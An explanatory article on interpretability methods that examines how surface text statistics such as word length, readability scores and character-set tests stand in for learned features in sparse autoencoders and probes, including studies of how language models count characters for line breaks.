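# Surface Proxies in Interpretability: When Word Length and Other Text Statistics Stand In for Learned Features

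## What is a learned feature, and what does it mean to measure it by a proxy?

A surface proxy is a statistic computed from text, such as average word length or the presence of certain marker words, that stands in for something harder to measure. Researchers use such proxies to try to work out what a unit inside a language model encodes. For example, they might use average word length as a proxy for formality, because formal English tends to use longer words. This work is part of interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the effort to understand what models learn and why they behave as they do. A proxy may match a unit's activity, match part of it, or merely occur alongside it, and a high correlation does not show which is the case.

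### Tokens, activations and features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For each token, every layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. Activations depend on the context as well as the token, so "bank" produces different activations in a sentence about rivers than in one about loans.

Early interpretability researchers looked for meaning in single positions of the list, known as neurons. Some neurons correspond to one recognisable property, but many are strongly active for several seemingly unrelated properties. The usual explanation, called the superposition hypothesis, is that a model encodes more properties than its lists have positions, so the properties have to share positions. Barez and colleagues still treat this as a hypothesis, since neurons with several meanings can arise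 even when there are enough neurons for each property to have its own.

Researchers therefore turned from neurons to directions. If h is the list of activations for a token, a direction φ is another list of the same length. The strength of φ on that token is the dot product φᵀh, which is the sum of the products of the entries at each position. A single neuron is the special case where φ has a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere. Some of what a model encodes does not take this form, and the survey describes the linear view as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

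Researchers have never agreed on one meaning of "feature". *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) considered three working definitions, including any function of the input and any property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but did not settle on one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) still lists neurons, linear directions and parts of circuits among the things called features. For questions about proxies, it is useful to define a feature narrowly, as a direction or single unit in the activations that researchers take to encode one property of the input.

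### Two ways of finding features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that finds directions without anyone naming a property beforehand. Its first layer, the encoder, turns the activations x into a much longer list of numbers fᵢ(x), one per feature, and sets negative values to zero. Its second layer, the decoder, holds a direction dᵢ for each feature and tries to rebuild the original activations as a weighted sum:

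x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where b is a constant list. Training penalises the error of the reconstruction and also the total size of the feature activations. The second penalty pushes most features to zero on any given token, so that a few active ones account for it.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on a middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, leaving about 12 million features to interpret. It is unclear to what extent these features are the model's own units. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues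 (2026) note that an SAE's decomposition is not unique, and that individual features can differ between SAEs trained separately on the same model.

A probe, by contrast, starts with a property that a person has named. The researcher collects texts with labels, say "formal" and "informal", records the model's activations h on them, and fits a simple classifier that predicts the label from the activations. A linear probe predicts ŷ = g(Wh + b), where training sets W and b, and g turns the result into a class or a number. High accuracy means that someone can recover the property from the activations. It doesn't show whether the model uses the property, or whether the probe found the property itself or something correlated with it. Barez and colleagues warn that a probe for parts of speech may be picking up word frequency. Neuroscientists met the same difficulty earlier. Hu and colleagues recount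 that experimenters can decode the category of a seen object from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it.

### How a feature gets its explanation

A trained SAE produces directions that are numbered but not named. To name one, researchers run the model over a large body of text, record where the feature is active, and write a short description of what the most active passages share, called the feature's explanation. Templeton and colleagues illustrate each feature with passages from the 20 texts that activate it most strongly. For one feature, nearly all the strongest activations are on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while weaker ones are also on references to similar bridges, other monuments and nearby tourist attractions. An explanation based only on the strongest activations would have missed these other places.

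Because there are millions of features, language models now write the feature descriptions. For each feature, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) gave Llama 3.1 70B a set of 40 passages, each 32 tokens long, drawn from different levels of activation and with the active tokens highlighted. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten of the most active passages plus five from each quartile of the nonzero activations. Sampling across activation levels corrects for the top examples showing only a narrow part of what activates a feature.

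Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAEVerbalizer* that an explanation written from the passages that activate a feature describes what those passages have in common, which need not be what the feature represents. Suppose the passages all come from contracts and court rulings. They share a formal tone, a legal subject, long words and long sentences, so the passages alone can't show which of the four the feature represents. Meng and colleagues instead train a model to produce an explanation from the feature's direction, without any passages. But both their training data and their reference answers are explanations that other systems wrote from passages, and they acknowledge that agreement with those references cannot establish that an explanation is correct.

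### Concept, statistic and feature

In the court-rulings case, it is easy to confuse three things. The first is whether a text, such as an email, is formal, which is a judgement about a concept, and sensible readers may differ on it. The second is the email's average word length, a surface statistic that anyone can compute by counting letters, even without knowing the language. The third is how active some SAE unit is on the email, which depends on the model and the SAE. A researcher who calls the unit a "formality feature" because it is more active on texts with longer words has made a claim about the concept but measured only word length and the unit's activity.

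Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that "feature" sometimes means an internal component of the model and sometimes a property of the input, such as positive sentiment. This double usage makes the two easy to confuse. Philosophers call the component the vehicle of a representation and the property its content. Once we distinguish them, we can ask what makes a given vehicle represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. We can also ask what makes a vehicle represent formality rather than the surface properties that formal texts happen to share.

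Existing definitions are fairly strict. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) discusses Freiesleben's two conditions for saying that part of a model represents a human concept: the part is active on instances of the concept, and manipulating it changes the role the concept plays in the model's prediction. Barez and colleagues likewise require a feature's activity to be both predictive of the concept and causally relevant to it. Neither definition includes word length or any other text statistic. A proxy is only an easier way to judge whether the conditions hold, and it is useful only to the extent that it is linked to the concept.

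That link is often loose. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) measured formality with the Heylighen–Dewaele F-score, a formula based on how often different parts of speech occur, and then asked a language model to judge whether a rewritten text was more or less formal than its source. The formula and the judge agreed in 73.3% of cases, compared with about 50% expected by chance. For reading difficulty, agreement was 73.2%. Some of the disagreement came from the judge's mistakes, since it agreed with a simple word count on text length in only 84.1% of cases.

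Some proxies require an additional inference. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) uses two readability measures to infer whether a model treats its user as an expert. One of them, the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, depends on the number of words per sentence and syllables per word. The study checked both measures against professionally written texts at different reading levels, which supports using them to measure how complex the language is. Inferring from complex language that the model treats its user as an expert relies on an analogy with people, who adjust their speech to what they think a listener knows.

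### Three uses of a proxy

Researchers use proxies to label and choose features and to check the results. The same statistic can serve all three purposes, but it causes different mistakes for each.

When researchers label a feature, they start with the feature and look for its meaning, which Meng and colleagues call the bottom-up approach. If a feature's activity rises with average word length, a researcher might label it "formal language", and a mistake would give that one feature a misleading name.

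To choose a feature, a researcher starts with a concept and looks for features that go with it. If the concept is formality and the proxy is word length, the researcher computes the average word length of every text in a collection, correlates it with each of several million features, and keeps the best match as "the formality feature". If this choice is wrong, all the work that follows is based on the wrong feature.

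A check can test a label or an intervention. To check labels, Templeton and colleagues measure specificity, the share of a feature's activations on which the concept is present. The same group had earlier studied features for concepts such as Arabic script and DNA sequences, which can be defined almost completely by a set of tokens, so the check was a calculation. They report that this method does not work for more abstract features, so they had another language model, Claude 3 Opus, rate the passages that activated the features. Sensitivity, the share of the concept's occurrences on which the feature is active, was harder to measure.

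An intervention changes the feature itself. Ablation removes it from the activations and steering adds it, and the researcher observes how the output changes. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) steered a model with features for informal language and scored the formality of its output. Steering strength correlated with formality score at −0.62 in English, −0.64 in Hebrew and −0.63 in Russian. The study also used separate language models to rule out the possibility that steering had merely garbled the text. A steering test is most convincing when the score is independent of whatever the researcher used to find the feature. For example, a researcher who picks a feature by word length and then confirms it by word length learns very little about formality.

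### Why correlation does not carry over

The reasoning behind many proxies has a simple form: word length goes with formality, the feature goes with word length, therefore the feature goes with formality. It is not valid. Let a be the correlation between proxy and concept, and b the correlation between proxy and feature, all measured on the same texts. The correlation between concept and feature can then lie anywhere in the range

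ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

The essay *when is correlation transitive* gives a short proof. Rescale the concept X, the proxy Y and the feature Z so that each has mean 0 and variance 1. Each of X and Z then splits into a part that follows the proxy and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it:

X = aY + √(1 − a²) U  
Z = bY + √(1 − b²) V

U is the variation in formality that word length does not account for, and V is the corresponding variation in the feature. Multiplying the two lines and taking the average gives a correlation between X and Z of ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) · r, where r is the correlation between U and V. Measurements of the proxy don't constrain r, which can take any value from −1 to 1. Those extremes give the two ends of the range of possible correlations between X and Z.

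| Proxy's correlation with both concept and feature | Lowest possible concept–feature correlation | Product ab | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 0.7 | −0.02 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

At 0.7, which most researchers would regard as a good result, the range runs from −0.02 to 1.00, so two good correlations are compatible with no relation between feature and concept. For example, texts might vary in formality and, independently and to the same degree, in technical vocabulary, with average word length equal to the sum of the two. Word length then correlates at 0.71 with each. A feature that tracks technical vocabulary perfectly would look like a decent formality feature by this proxy, even though it has nothing to do with formality. Technical vocabulary is a nuisance here, meaning a property distinct from the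 concept that can affect a measurement meant for the concept. The last column shows the opposite error, where a feature can match the concept perfectly and still have only a middling correlation with the proxy.

If a proxy has positive correlations a and b with two other variables, those variables are certain to correlate positively with each other only when a² + b² exceeds 1, a condition that *Inferring network properties from time series using transfer entropy and mutual information* cites from Langford and colleagues. If a and b are equal, each must be above about 0.71. In *A Universal Vibe?*, steering strength has a correlation of −0.62 with formality score. The score would have to correlate above about 0.78 with formality as readers judge it for these two correlations alone to guarantee that stronger steering meant less formal text.

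The expected correlation between concept and feature is higher than the worst case. For variables drawn at random, in a precise geometric sense, it is the product ab, which is positive whenever a and b are. But two correlations of 0.5 give an expected correlation of only 0.25, and this average applies only when nothing else is known about the variables. Formality, word length and technical vocabulary occur together for reasons, not at random, and knowing those reasons is a better guide than the average.

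### Confounding and Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop tracking its target once people select or optimise by it. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define the effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, of the statistical relation between a goal and its proxy, and they distinguish several ways it happens. Many proxies mislead without any optimisation, and the law does not cover those cases.

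Suppose genre affects both word length and formality, so that contracts have long words and a formal tone, while chat messages have neither. Word length and formality will correlate strongly across a mixed collection, but the correlation may vanish among contracts alone because genre no longer varies. Manheim and Garrabrant describe this pattern, which statisticians call confounding, as an ignored shared cause. It can mislead a researcher who compares a single feature with average word length, even if the feature wasn't chosen for that correlation. The remedy is to compare texts within a genre.

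A failure is Goodhart-style in the strict sense only when researchers use the proxy to select something. They do this when they pick the one feature in several million that correlates best with word length, increase the steering strength until a formality score moves, or keep the highest-scoring of several draft explanations.

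## What does word length stand in for, and do models represent it?

Longer English words tend to be rarer, come from Latin, appear in technical or official writing, make a text harder to read, and take up more tokens. A feature whose activity rises with average word length could encode any of these properties. It could also encode length itself, because some language models compute how many characters a token or a line contains.

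### What goes with word length

The link with rarity has the most evidence behind it. In 1935 the linguist George Zipf showed that frequent words tend to be short. *Direct and indirect evidence of compression of word lengths* (2023) reports the same pattern in speech, measuring length as duration, in 46 languages from 14 families. Pimentel, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Optimality of Word Lengths*, write Zipf's law as

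length(w) ∝ −log p(w)

where p(w) is the share of running text that the word w makes up. Because of the logarithm, each tenfold drop in frequency should add about the same number of letters, whether the word goes from common to less common or from rare to very rare.

In 2011, Piantadosi and colleagues proposed a rival account that links length to surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it. Under this account, a word is long if it is usually hard to predict in context. Pimentel and colleagues compared the two accounts in 13 languages, using neural language models to estimate surprisal, and found that frequency predicted length better. Meylan and Griffiths (2017), in *Word forms—not just their lengths—are optimized for efficient communication*, had reached a similar result for the 25,000 most frequent dictionary words in each language they studied. *How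 to Compute the Probability of a Word* (2024) reports that correcting the calculation of surprisal weakens its correlation with English word length.

The evidence therefore favours frequency, but word length correlates with both frequency and predictability in context, and a language model trained to predict the next token would plausibly encode both. A feature that encodes either how rare a word is or how unexpected it is in context would be more active on texts with long words, so a researcher cannot tell from average word length which of the two the feature encodes.

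Word length may also stand in for how unusual a word's spelling or sound is. Meylan and Griffiths measured how improbable a word's sequence of letters or sounds is, given the rest of the vocabulary. "Depth" is shorter than "ground" but has a more unusual sequence (17.86 bits against 12.85). In 30 of 31 comparisons based on sounds, this measure correlated with word frequency more strongly than length did. Meylan and Griffiths conclude that length roughly approximates how distinctive a word's form is.

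The link with Latin is visible in the 30-word opening sentence of the Gettysburg Address. Eight of the words come from Latin ("continent", "nation", "conceived", "liberty", "dedicated", "proposition", "created" and "equal"), and they average 7.9 letters. The other 22 are Germanic and average 3.6. But 12 of those 22 are grammatical words such as "and" and "the", which are short and frequent in almost any text. Without them, the Germanic words average 4.7 letters, so part of the apparent effect of origin is due to word frequency.

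Word length correlates with register partly because technical and official writing draws heavily on Latin vocabulary. There are many exceptions, such as the short technical terms "byte", "gene" and "tort" and the long everyday words "grandmother" and "butterfly".

With reading difficulty, part of the link is there by definition. The Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which estimates the school grade a reader needs, is

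grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

Raising the average from 1.4 to 1.6 syllables per word adds about 2.4 grades. A researcher who finds that a feature correlates with both word length and this grade level has partly measured the same thing twice. The formula also depends on punctuation. Lincoln's sentence has 48 syllables and scores at grade 15, but splitting it into two 15-word sentences, without changing any words, would lower the score to about grade 9.

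Finally, long words tend to take more tokens. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (Sato and Sasano, 2026) describes byte-pair encoding, a common way to build a model's vocabulary. It starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair, so frequent strings become single tokens while rare words stay split into pieces. A feature that is active on the second and later pieces of any split word would then correlate with average word length without encoding length. Word length and token length can also differ, since a long, rare word may consist of several short tokens.

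Sato and Sasano also measured how much token length can distort a test for a different property. They trained a small network to judge from a token's embedding (the list of numbers a model first looks up for that token) whether the token contains a given letter. Longer tokens are more likely to contain any letter, so the network could beat chance by detecting length alone. When Sato and Sasano gave the positive and negative examples the same distribution of lengths, accuracy fell from 88.0% to 84.0% on the open model GPT-J and from 79.4% to 75.5% on GPT-2, with chance at 50%. Length therefore inflated the original accuracy, but it explained only about a tenth of GPT-J's advantage over chance.

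### Labels that mention long words

The website Neuronpedia publishes pages on many individual SAE features, usually with an explanation written by a language model. Feature 125483, from layer 11 of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, has two explanations. According to one, it activates on long, multisyllabic "fancy" words, especially Latinate or technical terms, with "interface", "analgesic", "real-time" and "experience" as examples. According to the other, it activates on content about technological advances and social critique.

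The two explanations agree on many texts, because essays about technology contain many long Latinate words. They disagree when subject and word length come apart:

| Text | If the feature encodes "fancy" words | If it encodes technology and social critique |
|---|---|---|
| "analgesic" in a leaflet about headaches | active | inactive |
| "app" in an essay on surveillance | inactive | active |
| "automation" in the same essay | active | active |
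| "bread" in a recipe | inactive | inactive |

Only the first two rows can help decide between the explanations. The examples in the first explanation offer a weak hint: "interface" and "real-time" would suit either explanation, but "analgesic" is an odd word to find under technology. The hint is weak because we don't have the surrounding passage, which might have been a critique of the drug industry.

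Neuronpedia also lists the feature's density, the share of tokens on which it is active, as 0.354%, or about one token in 280. That is too low for the first explanation to be correct as written. Five of the 30 words in Lincoln's sentence have three or more syllables, and a feature active on all such words would have a density many times higher. If the feature does respond to long words, it responds to only a small subset of them, and the explanation doesn't say how those words differ from the rest.

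Neuronpedia describes feature 88705 as responding more strongly to long, multisyllabic nouns for internal states or positions of dependency, such as "anticipation", "mercy" or a placeholder name. If both length and meaning matter, the feature should be inactive on "hope", which is too short, and on "refrigerator", which has the wrong meaning. But "mercy" fits the length condition badly, with only five letters and two syllables. An explanation based only on internal states would cover "anticipation" and "mercy" equally well, and would also predict activity on "hope". The feature is active on 0.059% of tokens, about one in 1,700, which suits a narrow meaning better than a general response to long nouns.

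The boldest of these explanations is for feature 5539, from layer 24 of Google's Gemma-3-12B. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote that the feature responds to token length, with strong activity on longer words whatever they mean. Such a feature should be active on every page of ordinary prose, but Neuronpedia lists feature 5539's density as 0.000%, which after rounding means fewer than one token in 200,000. The page refers to 392,802 prompts of 256 tokens each, or about 100 million tokens. If the density comes from those prompts, the feature was active on at most about 500 tokens.

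The feature's density is too low for it to be responding to length in general. The few tokens that activate it may just happen to be long, or it may activate only on extremely long tokens, in which case the explanation omits the most important part. The tokens that the feature makes more likely in the model's output don't support the length explanation either, since they include short ones such as "PR", "PA" and "OB" as well as "offsetHeight". This is weaker evidence than the density, because a feature can respond to one property of the input and promote a different one in the output.

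### Token length in the embeddings

Language models can learn to represent token length. A model receives each token as a number from a fixed vocabulary, with no information about its spelling, so anything its embeddings contain about the number of letters must come from training. Still, a simple linear regression on the embeddings of a model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens recovers the number of characters per token very accurately, once oddities such as a token made of 512 spaces are removed. The regression gives a direction in the sense used so far, because adding a fixed amount of it corresponds to one more character, whether the token goes from three characters to four or from four to five.

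*Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models on Surface Information of Tokens* (Hiraoka and Okazaki, 2024) tested several models with a small non-linear network instead of the regression. For LLaMA2-7B, the mean squared error was 0.35, or a typical error of about 0.6 characters. For Word2Vec, an older method that learns a word's vector from the words around it, the mean squared error was 9.48, or a typical error of about three characters.

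This comparison bears on whether the network was recovering length itself or only something correlated with it. Word2Vec vectors also reflect how words are used, so we would expect them to do better if rarity and meaning were enough to predict length precisely. However, Hiraoka and Okazaki point out that the models had different vocabularies and training texts, which may also have affected the results. Their network was also non-linear, so its success does not by itself show that length lies along a single direction.

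Recovering length from embeddings does not show that a model uses it. Breaking lines in fixed-width text should depend on token length, but informal experiments on the characters-per-token direction gave conflicting results. In Pythia-70m, a small open model, removing the direction or adding more of it hardly changed where the model placed line breaks, while a similar intervention in another model had a large effect.

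### How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied line breaks much more thoroughly in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. Source code, emails and court rulings often have lines of limited width, so a model that learns to predict them has to learn where lines end. The researchers rewrapped prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters. At every width, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted the line breaks with high probability by the third line.

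Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the task with a text limited to 50 characters per line. The current line is 42 characters long and ends in "also called". If the next word is "tin", it fits, bringing the line to 46 characters. If the next word is "aluminum", the line would reach 51, so the model should predict a line break instead. To predict this correctly, the model needs the length of the current line, the width of earlier lines and the length of a word it has not yet produced.

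The computation starts from the token lengths in the embeddings. Attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, approximately add up these lengths. Just after a line break, a typical counting head gives nearly all its weight to the break. A few tokens later, it spreads its weight over the most recent tokens. Its output is roughly the number of tokens in the line times an average token length of about four characters, with a correction if the tokens are longer or shorter than average. Different heads cover different distances from the break. Together, five heads in the first layer account for 93% of the variance in the character count (R² = 0.93), and eleven heads in the first two layers account for 97%.

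The model also counts the characters between line breaks and stores the total at each break as the line width. Other heads, called "boundary heads", compare the current count with this width. Each boundary head rotates the representation of the count to line up with a slightly larger width, so it gives most weight to the earlier line break when the current line is almost full. A single head would produce similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

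In the last step, the model compares the number of characters remaining on the line with the length of the word it is about to predict. Late in the network, the two quantities vary along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't. Gurnee and colleagues computed such a boundary from average activations and tested it on real text. It identified where lines should end with an AUC of 0.91 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

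### The count lies on a curve

When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variance took six dimensions. Yet a linear probe on the activations after layer 1 predicts the count with an R² of 0.985. By the usual standards, that score would establish a single "character count" direction, but a regression can find a direction along which such a curve advances steadily without capturing its bends.

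The curve keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable while their activations stay at a similar overall size. Placing 150 counts on a straight line would either require very large activations at the far end or leave gaps too small to tell neighbours apart. The curve also allows the boundary heads to rotate one count into alignment with another. If count and width each lay on a straight line, comparing them would mean multiplying two numbers, and the product would rise steadily without a threshold to mark the end of the line of text.

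Ten features together cover the curve. Gurnee and colleagues found them with a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE, which they trained to find 10 million features. Each of the ten is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 characters or 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count rises. At most counts, two of the ten are active.

A researcher who kept only the features that correlate with the character count would miss those arranged this way. Suppose a feature is active between 45 and 65 characters, and the character counts in a test are spread evenly up to 110. The feature's activity rises towards the middle of the line and falls again afterwards, so its correlation with the count is about zero. Yet whenever it is active, it narrows the count to a range of 20 characters.

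Sinii and Balagansky (2026), in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, avoided the problem by looking for features whose average activity varies strongly with position in the line, in any pattern. In Llama-3.1-8B, one of the top features by this measure is most active about 62 characters after the last line break. They also found that machine-written explanations of such features were often plausible but left out their role in counting. So errors occur in both directions, and a feature that tracks a surface statistic can be given an explanation about something else.

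Gurnee and colleagues had similar trouble telling their own features apart. At first they saw dozens that were vaguely about line breaks, and reading the passages that activated each feature most strongly did not reveal how they differed. The differences became clear only on synthetic texts with known line widths.

Their first attempt, which used probes and interventions without any features, had also gone badly. They later explained that they had trained probes for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. These were natural quantities to probe for, but slightly wrong. The researchers had not known that they needed to distinguish position from width, or that the model represents the width only at the line breaks.

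### Does the count affect the output?

Gurnee and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, in an early layer, they removed the dimensions of the activations that contain the curve, and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of random dimensions. The model's predictions became much worse when the next token was a line break and changed little otherwise. If the removed dimensions had been generally useful, predictions of other tokens would have become worse too.

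The second test replaced one count with another. In the "aluminum" example the true count is 42. Gurnee and colleagues subtracted the average activation for that count and added the average for a different count c:

new activation = old activation − μ₄₂ + μ_c

where μ is the average over all tokens with the given count. They did this at three neighbouring early layers and for the last two tokens of the line, adjusting the earlier of the two to match. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether the model broke the line. The text stayed the same throughout, so differences in vocabulary, subject or register could not have caused the change.

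A third experiment made the model's character count differ from the true count. Some of the counting heads also respond to the string "@@", which in records of changes to source code marks a place where counting might sensibly restart. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" text without changing the line's length drew those heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Gurnee and colleagues tried 180 two-character strings. Most had a moderate effect, and the few that strongly disrupted the prediction were mostly delimiters or related to code. The number of characters since the last line break is therefore a proxy for what the model computes, and although it is excellent on ordinary prose, it is poor near certain symbols.

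### Which models count, and what they count

Models differ in how well they represent this statistic. Sinii and Balagansky found a peak R² of 0.868 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.791 for Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.363 for GPT-2. GPT-2 was also poor at predicting line breaks, with its largest version getting 19.7% right, compared with 63.8% for the much smaller Pythia-410m. Sinii and Balagansky suggest that training data explains the difference. Evidence that one model encodes a surface statistic does not necessarily apply to another.

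Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, repeated the causal test on Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the three dimensions that encode most of the count at layer 5 sharply increased the error in placing line breaks, while removing three random dimensions had almost no effect. They then trained the model to bring its representation of the count closer to an ideal helix, without training on its output. This reduced the average error from 13.5 characters to 7.3, but copying only the improved helix into the original model reduced it only to 12.9. The count in those three dimensions matters for line breaks, but most of the improvement came from changes elsewhere in the activations.

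"Character count" may also be too narrow a name. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct for sentences with a given number of words and found three attention heads whose combined output grows as the end of the sentence approaches. The model uses the same heads when it reads several random strings of equal length and has to predict where the next one ends. Replacing the activations at the closing marks of the earlier strings changed the predicted length of the next one. The heads also compare positions with target lengths using the same geometry that Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A researcher who studied these heads only on random strings might conclude that they count characters, but they track more generally how much remains before a target.

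### "Only a surface statistic" is also a claim

A correlation with word length does not establish that a feature encodes length, just as a correlation with formality would not establish that it encodes formality. The feature might instead encode rarity, Latin origin or the division of words into tokens. Saying that it encodes only word length is still a claim about what the model represents, so length should not be accepted by default. For feature 5539, the density rules out the general form of "length regardless of meaning", even though that reading sounds cautious.

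To defend the interpretation of feature 125483 as "long words", a researcher would have to compare words that differ in length but match in frequency, origin, subject and number of tokens. If the feature's activity still varied with length, the researcher would then change that activity and check whether anything that depends on length, such as the position of a line break, also changed.

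## How well do exactly defined text proxies match features?

Word length correlates with so many other properties that a feature's correlation with it is hard to interpret. Some text properties are much less ambiguous, such as whether a character belongs to the Arabic script or whether a word starts with S. If a proxy for one of these properties fails to match a feature, the mismatch cannot be due to vagueness in the concept.

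Bricken, Templeton and colleagues made the most careful early use of such proxies in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They trained an SAE with 4,096 features on the activations of the 512 neurons in a one-layer language model, then studied four of the features in detail. Each seemed to respond to one kind of text: Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences, or base64, which encodes computer data with 64 ordinary characters.

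### Turning a character set into a score

For each kind of text, Bricken and colleagues wrote a formula for how much more likely a string s is in that context than in the training data as a whole:

score(s) = log( P(s | context) / P(s) )

A positive score means the string is more typical of the context than of text in general. They chose a logarithm because a feature's activity roughly adds to the logarithms of the model's output probabilities, so they expected features to follow log-likelihoods.

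The proxy estimates P(s) by multiplying the overall frequencies of the tokens in the string. For DNA, it sets P(s | context) to the probability of a random string of the letters A, T, C and G, each with probability 1/4. Suppose a string consists of the tokens "CAT" and "GAT", and each makes up one token in 100,000. The string's probability is (1/4)⁶, or about 1 in 4,000, as DNA and 1 in 10 billion as general text, so its score is about 14.7. The proxy always scores at least two tokens together, because "CAT" alone could easily mean the animal. The base64 formula works the same way, with probability 1/64 for each permitted character and 10⁻¹⁰ for any other.

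Arabic and Hebrew text is too structured to model as random strings, but its characters occupy known blocks of Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character. By Bayes' rule, the score equals log( P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic) ). Bricken and colleagues set P(Arabic | s) to 1 if every character came from the Arabic blocks and to 10⁻¹⁰ otherwise, which makes the proxy close to a yes-or-no test. Arabic script makes up about 0.13% of the training tokens, so a purely Arabic string scores about 6.6, and one with any outside character scores about −16.

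A feature can also respond to the text before the current token, so the researchers scored strings of different lengths ending at that token and kept the highest score.

### The correlations

Bricken and colleagues correlated each proxy with its feature's activity. They also trained a second model on the same data from a different random start, and looked in it for the feature with the most similar activity.

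| Context | Correlation with the proxy | Correlation with the closest feature in the second model | What explains much of the mismatch with the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.80 (proxy reduced to yes or no) | 0.92 | The proxy misses DNA written with spaces or punctuation |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 | Other features cover some Arabic tokens |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 | Another feature covers partial characters, and the proxy excludes spaces and punctuation |
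| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 | The proxy also counts hexadecimal strings |

The Arabic feature matches Arabic script more closely when its activation is stronger, which a single correlation doesn't show. Arabic script accounts for 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, about 600 times its share of the training data. This share ranges from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation is above 5. Bricken and colleagues put more weight on the strong activations because these affect the model's predictions more. They also accept that inconsistent weak activations may mean that a feature's direction is slightly off.

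Sensitivity is lower. For a rare property, if we treat both the feature and the proxy as either on or off, their correlation is roughly the square root of specificity times sensitivity. With a specificity of 0.81, a correlation of 0.74 would imply a sensitivity of about 0.68. The actual calculation used graded activity, so this estimate is rough, but it suggests the feature misses a good deal of Arabic text.

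### What the disagreements revealed

To find out why, Bricken and colleagues read passages where the feature and the proxy disagreed. In a random sample, the Arabic feature was inactive on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", and a different feature specific to Arabic script was active there instead. Some Arabic characters also take two tokens. On these, the main feature is typically active only on the last token, while another feature is active on the first. The proxy correctly marked all of this text as Arabic, but several features together represented it.

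In all but two of the examined disagreements between the DNA feature and its proxy, the feature was responding to real DNA that the proxy had missed. For example, the proxy fails on "TGG AGT" because of the space. The feature was also active on the punctuation in "5'-TCT", before the DNA letters begin, and ablating the feature made the model worse at predicting the letters that followed. In the one case where the proxy was positive and the feature was inactive, the text was DNA, and the feature became active on the next token.

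The base64 proxy, by contrast, was too broad. Hexadecimal strings score highly on it because base64 permits all their characters (digits and the letters A to F), even though the model's activations contain a separate feature for them. An overly broad proxy can greatly lower a correlation. If a feature were active on every base64 token and no others, but an on-or-off proxy flagged seven times as many tokens, the correlation would be about 0.38.

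Two further features respond to parts of base64 itself. One is active mainly on digits. The tokeniser would normally have merged two neighbouring digits into one token, so the character after a single-digit token is probably not a digit. The other feature responds to base64 that encodes readable text, a distinction that Bricken and colleagues had not thought to look for. In a smaller SAE with 512 features, one feature covered all base64 strings. How well a proxy matches any single feature depends partly on the size of the SAE, because a larger one may divide the same property among more features.

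A poor proxy can cause a low correlation. The base64 feature had a correlation of only 0.38 with its proxy but 0.85 with its counterpart in the second model, so it was not simply noisy. A researcher who discarded every feature with a proxy correlation below 0.5 would have lost it. The agreement between the two models doesn't confirm the label, however, because the researchers could have mislabeled the same feature in both.

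Explaining disagreements after the fact is risky, because an inventive reader can excuse almost any mismatch. These explanations are credible because most of them can be checked. For example, the hexadecimal feature exists, and the second Arabic feature is active exactly where the first one has gaps.

### Testing the features by intervention

Bricken and colleagues also tested whether the features affected the model's output. They ran the model on a passage, subtracted the Arabic feature's contribution from the activations on every token, and then ran the rest of the model. Its predictions of Arabic text became worse. The only predictions that improved were of punctuation that other scripts also use. The effects were larger where the feature had been more active.

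For the reverse test, they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and fixed the Arabic feature at its highest observed value. The model would normally have continued counting, but with the feature fixed it produced text that matched the feature's label.

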